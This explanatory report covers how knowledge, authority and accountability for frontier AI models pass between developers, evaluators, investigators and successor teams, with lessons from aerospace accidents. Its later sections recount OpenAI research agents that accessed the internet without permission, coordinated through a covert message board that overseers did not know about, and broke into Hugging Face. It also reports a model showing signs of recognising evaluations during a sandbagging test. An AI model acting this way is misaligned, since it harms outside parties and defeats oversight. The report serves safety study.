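# Handing over responsibility for safety-critical AI systems between developers, evaluators and successor teams

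## What is transferred when an AI system is handed over?

In AI safety, a handover is the transfer of an AI system, knowledge about it, or the duty to act on that knowledge from one team to another. The systems discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers could use them to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many now also run as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, so they can do damage even without an attacker.

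No single team handles a safety-critical AI model throughout its life. The developer trains it and passes it to staff who deploy it and to outside evaluators, who test the model or review the developer's claims about its risks. Investigators may need it after an accident. Eventually the people who built it move on, and a successor team takes over. At each handover, the second team may never learn something the first team knew, and each may assume that the other has done the checking.

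### System, knowledge, authority, accountability

A handover can transfer up to four things: the system, knowledge about it, authority over it and accountability for it. Outsiders seldom receive the model's files. They usually get network access to an interface that accepts text and returns the model's output. Knowledge includes how the developer trained the model, which faults its staff have seen, and what they tested and skipped. Authority is the power to stop the model, change it or delay its release. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the result, which includes explaining what went wrong and bearing the consequences.

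Outside evaluators can be given access to a model without much authority. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation in which the evaluator METR began. The evaluators received several versions of the model, but not the one released to the public. They could not fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), which is one way to find out what a model can do. They had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share their findings outside the company. Nobody had formally agreed that those findings would inform the release. After some people took METR for an auditor, it published a clarification. It said that the work had not amounted to meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard it as an audit of GPT-4 or of Anthropic's Claude, which it had tested on similar terms.

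The handover to outside testers transferred part of the system and some knowledge, but no authority or accountability. Outsiders had tested GPT-4, but most of what that fact seemed to imply was wrong. OpenAI's own account, which METR quotes, acknowledged that the final version solved problems better than the versions tested, and that a reliable judgment would need new experiments on the final version. This was an open item, meaning a known question still unresolved at handover, and it was in print on the day of release.

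### One model from training to a new team

Suppose a developer spends months training a model named Larch, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint behaves somewhat differently from the one before, so anyone told that Larch passed a test first needs to know which checkpoint was tested.

The developer's own staff use Larch to write code and run experiments before the public hears of it. This handover is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the company, but it can lead to harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a check done only at release would have missed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads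 the evaluator Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Apollo would presumably do some of the earlier testing this implies, which gives him an interest in the claim, but the Hugging Face case supports it. Some outside assessments already cover internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a schedule unrelated to any product launch.

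#### From developer to evaluator

As release approaches, the developer hands Larch to an outside evaluator. The evaluator may have weeks to test it, though some testers told Axios that they now get days. It first signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from such agreements, which require evaluators to get written approval before they publish and treat the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential. The evaluator may also limit which of its own staff know about the model. METR (2026) described a scheme with six levels of confidentiality, in which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

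What an evaluator receives depends on the developer and the test. OpenAI lists early checkpoints, selected results from its own evaluations and, where the work calls for it, versions with fewer safeguards. Safeguards are protections a developer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. An evaluator may want to test Larch without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and with them to measure how well they hold, since a good result on the second test doesn't show what the model can do without them.

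OpenAI has also given some evaluators the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of why evaluators ask for it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead the developer to block its deployment. The answers were almost all correct. But in 52% of those runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation, so the good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo could not have found those signs from the answers alone.

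Results also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and settings to try to get the best performance a model is capable of. In one set of cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the same playbook cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million. An evaluator who receives Larch without the developer's knowledge of how to run it can therefore underestimate what it can do.

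The developer can also hand over an argument instead of a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR (2026) reviewed this kind of reasoning in the part of an Anthropic risk report that argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, acknowledges that such reviews are inherently limited because documents describe the design a developer intended, and the system in operation may differ. A developer's statement of fact that the evaluator relies on without checking is called an attestation.

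#### From evaluator back to the people who decide

The evaluator now knows things the developer does not, and a second handover must return that knowledge to whoever can delay or change Larch. The developer has held that authority throughout. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement rather than replace a company's internal safety processes and governance. The evaluator can hope that someone with power reads the findings and responds. OpenAI reports responding in this way for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. It asked outsiders to review its method of estimating the worst misuse, changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR has also tried working inside a developer, in an embedded exercise at Anthropic.

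The public learns about all this mostly from the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. It often summarizes what outside evaluators found. System cards differ in how much they explain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, so that readers can see what a test measured and how its result affected decisions.

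The version of Larch that the developer then releases may differ from the one that was tested. In a case from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network on all twelve attempts. The UK institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released that year. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had tested models without the guardrails of the public versions, and it described the results as a minimum, not an upper limit. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Both statements can be true, because the test established that the model has the underlying ability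 but did not measure how well the released safeguards contain it.

#### From developer to incident investigator

Some months after release, agents running on Larch do something that nobody asked for, harming another company. The developer calls in outside investigators. Unlike evaluators, who assess what a model might do, investigators have to establish what it did, so they depend on records that the developer holds. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They gained a lot of knowledge, but OpenAI kept the authority to decide what to fix. Under the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI defined the dates that the investigators could examine, and its planned remedies were out of scope.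 OpenAI could also require them to redact non-public information from the published text.

#### From one team to its successor

A year later, the developer reorganises. The engineers who built the monitoring for Larch move to a new project, and a successor team takes over. Its position is almost the opposite of the evaluator's. It gets the whole system, the power to change it and the blame if it fails, but it knows only what its predecessors wrote down or thought to mention. One of them might have loosened a filter for a week to stop a flood of false alarms and never tightened it again, and the new team would have no reason to check the setting, even though it has full authority to correct it.

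This kind of handover can also fail to transfer authority. The new team may be responsible for the monitoring while a product manager who has never heard of the team has the power to switch Larch off. One safeguard is acceptance, the receiving team's explicit confirmation of what it has received, understood and taken responsibility for. Without it, the old team can believe it has passed on a duty that the new team does not know it has.

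### Who evaluates frontier models

Few organisations have the skills and security to test these models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded mainly by donations and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes substantial use of free access to their models. Most of its testing needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* appears with a list of fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without company involvement and therefore without a handover.

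Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks and built the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI has used as an outside check. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some decline the payment.

The British and American governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In an earlier post, the institute judged the science too young for any evaluation to certify a system as safe, and described its tests as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has had three names since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.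 By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Developers supply it with versions that have reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, found that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

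Apart from a few legal duties, nearly all of this depends on consent. Tom's Hardware notes in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the American agreements are voluntary. The White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary too. The administration completed its text in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the next month. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, which was a first according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarised press reports that the White House asked both companies later that month to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials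 had examined them. METR, in partnership with Anthropic, published an evaluation of one of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, on the day it launched. Which evaluator receives a model can depend on a company's choice or a government's request as much as on the risk.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were nonetheless expanding their work with outside evaluators that autumn, amid questions about the evaluators' independence. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the established groups too close to the companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to how evaluators get access. Companies give it voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side", which leads to short testing windows and limited access.

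## How have handovers failed in other safety-critical industries?

AI companies largely decide what the public learns about handovers between developers and evaluators. Spaceflight and aviation have a longer and more open record. After a serious accident, official investigators question staff, review internal documents and publish an account of who knew what and when. Readers can often find exactly where information stopped being passed on. In each of the four accidents below, two in spaceflight and two in aviation, someone had the decisive information beforehand or could have got it with an ordinary test.

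### Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)

On 23 September 1999 NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars, passed behind the planet and never made contact again. The loss is famous for a mix-up of units, but that is only part of the explanation. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reported early on that one team had used English units and another metric. Its director, Edward Stone, instead emphasized "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) deals mostly with the causes of that inability.

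Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft, and its staff in Denver operated it in flight while JPL navigated. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels and periodically fired small thrusters to remove the momentum the wheels had built up. Each firing also nudged it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the nudge and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out the trajectory. A written interface specification required newton-seconds, but the file was in pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators, who read the figures as newton-seconds, counted less than a quarter of each nudge.

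The navigators had signs of trouble for five months. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators modelled the thruster firings themselves, using email notifications of when each one happened. They began using the corrected files in April 1999 and within a week could see that the files understated the firings' effect on the trajectory. They had difficulty judging the size of the error because the Doppler shift of a radio signal measures motion only along the line of sight to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it. As the spacecraft neared Mars, estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put its path closer to the planet than the other estimates did. Nobody resolved these discrepancies, which the navigators raised informally and tried to sort out by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting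 anomalies and following them to a conclusion.

The navigators also hardly knew the spacecraft. A different team had done the navigation work during development, and none of its members moved to operations. The new team joined shortly before launch. It had attended neither of the main design reviews and had not helped test the ground software. It was already flying an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, and expected this one to be much the same. But the new spacecraft had a lopsided solar array, so the pressure of sunlight kept turning it, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators also learned only long after launch that the spacecraft calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the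 result to Earth. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

On 15 September the team made a course correction that should have brought the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the following week the team's estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometres. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had finished the necessary analysis and tests, and the arrival sequence went ahead. The orbiter actually came within 57 kilometres of the planet. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later they had the explanation.

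The board named the units error as the single root cause. But NASA's rules define a root cause as the first controllable failure in the chain, which favours the original mistake over any later failure to catch it. The board observed that mistakes happen on spacecraft projects and that the project's processes usually catch them. It also found that the project plan had not provided for "a careful handover" from development to a very busy operations project, which was running three missions at once. That finding seems at least as important as the units error.

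The board made its recommendations for a sister spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, which was weeks from landing. It asked JPL to recall key members of the development team, hold face-to-face meetings between developers and operators, and give the navigators a resident specialist in the system that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. It also recommended that the people who used the ground software sign it off themselves, and that anyone who raised a concern stay involved until the project had formally closed it.

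NASA lost the lander too. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, which compares five accidents, concludes that the software most likely mistook a false signal for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors in the lander's legs could produce such a signal briefly as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the programmers made no allowance for it. This was also a handover failure, but it occurred between the engineers and the programmers, so briefing the navigators better could not have prevented it.

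### Ariane 5 flight 501 (1996)

The first Ariane 5, Europe's new launcher, swerved off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. Its guidance depended on two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where they had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a part of the systems' software that Ariane 5 did not need.

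This software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it also kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could resume without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change something that worked.

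While it ran, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit was running the same code and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. By then it had sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

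Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80% and they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal velocity, this reasoning held only on Ariane 4's trajectory. The source code did not include the reasoning, and the board judged that the volume of project documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project knew Ariane 5's trajectory, but the partners had jointly agreed to leave it out of the requirements for the inertial units, so a supplier working from those requirements could not check the old limit against the new trajectory.

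Testing could still have caught the problem. The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new trajectory. The project had also planned to run the real units in a ground simulation of the complete flight, but in 1992 it switched to software models of them, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this but still thought it a mistake, because previous use on Ariane 4 could not validate the units for a different rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

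Some of the board's fourteen recommendations were specific fixes, such as switching off the alignment software at lift-off, while the more general ones concerned inherited work. The board wanted reviewers to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it will receive, and to check each against the restrictions on the equipment's use, which suppliers should have to declare. It wanted projects to give the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code, and to have outsiders judge the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that checks had been done. It also asked for clearer authority and responsibility among the partners. Several partners, at different contractual levels, had taken part in the decision to leave the variable unprotected, which may be why none of them revisited it when the rocket changed.

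### Nimrod XV230 (2006)

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died, the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009; executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Manufacturers had created the danger through three design changes, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

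Between 2001 and 2005 three organisations produced a safety case for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence project team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

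BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These shares overlap, since H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. For many of the open hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work.

QinetiQ's role was to catch such problems. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without proper supervision, also signed off without reading the reports carefully. It then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 as "tolerable". Another warning came in November 2004, when the same type of duct ruptured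 on a different Nimrod.

Each organisation had a reason to rely on the others. BAE Systems had a customer and an independent adviser who were supposed to find its omissions. The adviser was reviewing the work of the company that knew the aircraft best, and the ministry had the manufacturer's analysis and the adviser's signature. In Haddon-Cave's words, the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking". Nearly everybody also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Meanwhile, the ministry was going through years of reorganisation and had set its logistics branch a target of cutting costs by 20%.

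BAE Systems was found to have concealed the gaps on purpose, so calling all this a misunderstanding would be too kind. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, the company apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its internal procedures, a narrower admission than deliberate concealment. But the concealment succeeded only because two other organisations signed without checking.

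Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, make them less ritualistic and more relevant to the actual dangers, and call them "risk cases". The review also called for changes to the relationship between the ministry and the two companies, and for a culture in which people ask questions. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of "duty holders", people with personal responsibility for safety. The lesson has lasted at least in written guidance, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as its example of what goes wrong.

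### Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019)

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which wrongly pushed the nose down. This software relied on a single sensor. Boeing had added it because the position of the engines tended to tip the aircraft's nose too high, which can lead to a stall.

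With the Boeing 737 MAX, the handover failed between the manufacturer and the regulator that had to certify the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the original safety assessment, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the aircraft's tail surface further than the assessment had assumed. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, an 18-month investigation by a US House of Representatives committee found that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA, was slow to hand over a formal assessment of the safety risk, and presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system.

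Boeing had evidence in 2012 that pilots might not cope with an MCAS malfunction. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic. Fortune (2020) quotes an email from that November in which one employee told another that the reaction time was long and asked whether the company should raise the system's risk rating. A higher rating might have brought a more thorough review. According to the committee, Boeing did not properly address the concern or inform the FAA, so only a few of the pilot's colleagues learned of the problem.

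Such ratings and labels affect how closely people check a system later. According to JURIST's *US House report faults Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX failures* (2020), which describes the committee's preliminary findings, MCAS received less scrutiny during certification because Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical. That classification should have been reviewed once engineers made the software more powerful. Boeing also withheld key information, including the existence of MCAS, from the pilots at the end of the chain.

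The FAA was also partly at fault. It had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, which the committee saw as an inherent conflict of interest. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", in the committee's words, as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). More complete information from Boeing might not have been enough, because the FAA did not always act on what it already had.

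These conclusions come from the staff of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority, who prepared the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). An unfinished FAA review was less critical of Boeing. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that an FAA office began examining the certification of MCAS in January 2019. Its draft found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that both Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about matters such as pilots' reaction time. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Boeing could meet every requirement when the certification itself rested on an assumption about pilots that a Boeing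 employee had the best reason to doubt.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA agreed that MCAS needed changing but did not think the risk justified more than a directive to airlines. By September 2020, with the fleet grounded, the FAA had tentatively approved several design changes to prevent another such accident. Those changes fix the aircraft but do not by themselves ensure that manufacturers will report future changes.

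### Four types of handover failure

These accidents suggest four types of failure, and more than one can occur in the same accident. A remedy for one type may do little for another. Leveson's other cases help show that these types of failure were not unique to the four projects.

In the Mars Climate Orbiter accident, the new team had the data but lacked the context to tell an ordinary discrepancy from a fatal one. Documents only partly solve this problem, because people have to know that something exists before they can look it up, and the navigators did not know that the spacecraft was transmitting the correct figures. This is why the board asked for people to move with the project as well as for more training.

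Ariane 5 failed because an inherited assumption no longer held. The new project received a component with an excellent record, but without the conditions under which it had earned that record. A better record makes people less likely to ask about those conditions. Leveson describes a similar attitude behind the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999, when a Titan rocket left it in a useless orbit. An engineer had entered a wrong constant for a software filter. The satellite's manufacturer had already found the filter unnecessary, but the project had kept it for consistency. The office in charge had stopped giving the software full-time attention because it was mature and had caused no trouble.

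With the Nimrod, each party assumed that another had checked. Adding a reviewer can make this worse, because everyone else then has another reason to be less careful. The Titan project had the same weakness. Several people each handled part of the process that produced the rocket's software constants, and investigators could not identify anyone in charge of the whole process. On launch day, the software showed that the rocket was not rotating. This had to be wrong, because the rocket was rotating with the Earth, but nobody was responsible for monitoring the reading.

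The 737 MAX is the clearest case of a change made after the assessment and not reported. In such cases the assessor may do everything properly, but the conclusion applies to a system that has since changed. Much the same happened with SOHO, a solar observatory that went silent for four months in 1998. Its operators had altered their procedures, partly to save money, without the proper documentation and review. The receiving side can do little to prevent this type of failure except insist on a new assessment before the system goes into use, because only the team that makes the change knows there is something to report.

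The Mars mission also had elements of the other types. The navigators assumed that the file met its specification, and the engineers who dropped the daily flip did not report the change. The team running Ariane's flight simulation relied on earlier tests of the inertial units, which had never covered the new trajectory.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Unlike AI models, all of these systems had fixed specifications, at least on paper. The Mars project's interface document specified newton-seconds, so an auditor with the document and the file could have found the error without understanding anything else about the mission. Ariane's limit was a number that anyone could calculate, and engineers later reproduced the failure on the ground. Nobody can check a frontier model in the same way, because developers train it towards the behaviour they want and then test it to see what they got.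 No document lists the inputs on which the model will behave well, so a supplier's declaration of restrictions, like the one Ariane's board wanted, would inevitably be incomplete.

This makes some of the four types harder to deal with. A careful reader could find Hazard H73 on a list, but no list includes a dangerous ability that testers have not yet brought out of a model. The British institute's cyberattack testers had not reached a ceiling, so they could not record a limit equivalent to 32,767. The effects of changes are also harder to confine. Boeing's engineers knew which function they were altering, but further training meant to improve one behaviour of a model can affect others that nobody thought to retest.

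This contrast is easy to overstate, because specifications protected these projects less than one might expect. In most of the accidents that Leveson studied, the components worked as specified, but their combination caused the disaster. Ariane's supplier built a unit that shut down on an error because the specification required it. The failures between people depended much less on the technology. The navigators used email for a problem that needed someone responsible for resolving it, and QinetiQ signed reports it had not read. Staff at an AI company or an evaluator could make the same mistakes.

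Another limitation of accident reports, whatever the technology, is that investigators examine the handovers that preceded a disaster but rarely the equally careless ones that did not. The reports can therefore show how a handover contributed to a loss, but not how much a bad handover raises the risk or how much a better one lowers it. Researchers have been able to test those questions in hospitals. Leveson found gaps even in the explanations. In several official reports, investigators blamed software but never examined in any depth how its developers had come to make the error.

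## What gets lost between teams inside an AI company?

Information goes missing between teams in the same company, as it did between the engineers and the programmers of Mars Polar Lander. This happens even though two such teams should have an easier handover than a manufacturer and its regulator, since they share an employer, can usually read each other's documents and have no customer to hide a defect from. The evidence on AI companies is thinner than the evidence an accident board collects. It comes from interviews with practitioners, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, and public statements and press reports about safety teams that OpenAI reorganised.

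### What researchers have found in AI teams

The first large interview studies predate ChatGPT. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They found that 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which an initially unnoticed flaw in the data causes problems for people at later stages, often once the system is in use. Poor documentation between organisations was one cause. The next year, in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists work with software engineers. The teams had the most trouble working together when deciding what the model should do, obtaining training data, and building the finished model into a product.

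*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Until about 2022, many studies found that teams kept no records of this work or kept only piecemeal ones. In one field study, practitioners had not properly documented how they chose a model's input variables and performance measures, which left the evaluation results ambiguous.

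Record-keeping has improved since then, and some companies now count it in staff appraisals. But standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who owns a document, and models change faster than people can describe them. A good document may not help if its reader lacks the background to use it. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the expertise or training for it. Engineers struggled to explain fairness test results to managers, and compliance staff struggled to turn policies into something engineers could build. More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than developing AI systems.

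The review is better evidence of what practitioners complain about than of how often lost information causes harm. Most of theVStudies used interviews (106), while three studies observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. Most looked at older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the same problems occur at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

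Sometimes each team has checked its own part, but the fault lies in how the parts fit together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that could find such faults. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how the components of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. About two-thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Some treated one component as if it were the whole system. For example, an audit of systems for classifying skin cancers measured only the model's performance.

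The audits assessed 33 qualities in total, of which only three were specific to integration. One was whether somebody had clear authority over decisions where parts meet, and just 7% of the documents assessed it. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor". Two-thirds divided the work among several roles, usually without stating who led it or answered for the result. That is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that failed the Nimrod. In one of the better examples, a radiologist and a data scientist spent hours together reading every case that an AI system had got wrong. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, so companies may have better unpublished methods.

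### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. By then, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 US states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. OpenAI therefore had reason to choose its words carefully, but the technical report gives enough dates to show what different groups of staff knew.

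In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in a shared software service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. The company had not intended these agents to communicate. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

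On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The responders traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability and found that they were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity took the service down. The next day, responders found evidence that something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, reported the flaw to the software's maker and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board, which the people leading the response did not know existed. Testing resumed on 7 July.

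Over the following week, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about other activity inside OpenAI prompted a new investigation. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

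### Where the information stopped

When testing resumed, one team had known about the message board for about six weeks and some responders had known for ten days, but the leaders of the July response had not heard of it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed this in a post that WIRED quotes: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that the investigators' theory that day was "wildly different" from what the company knows now. This is the best-documented loss of knowledge in the case because OpenAI itself says that some staff knew and the people in charge did not.

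Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarised the report as showing that the company knew in late May. Only one team knew, and the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

The responders knew only about the compromised service, so they promptly repaired it. Had they also known that agents had been exchanging messages and getting onto the internet since May, they would have had reason to suspect the models. The model that drove the break-in had been in training during those weeks. Rebuilding the service deleted the messages but left the model unchanged, and by 8 July its agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that it did not yet understand the wider implications when it restarted the tests.

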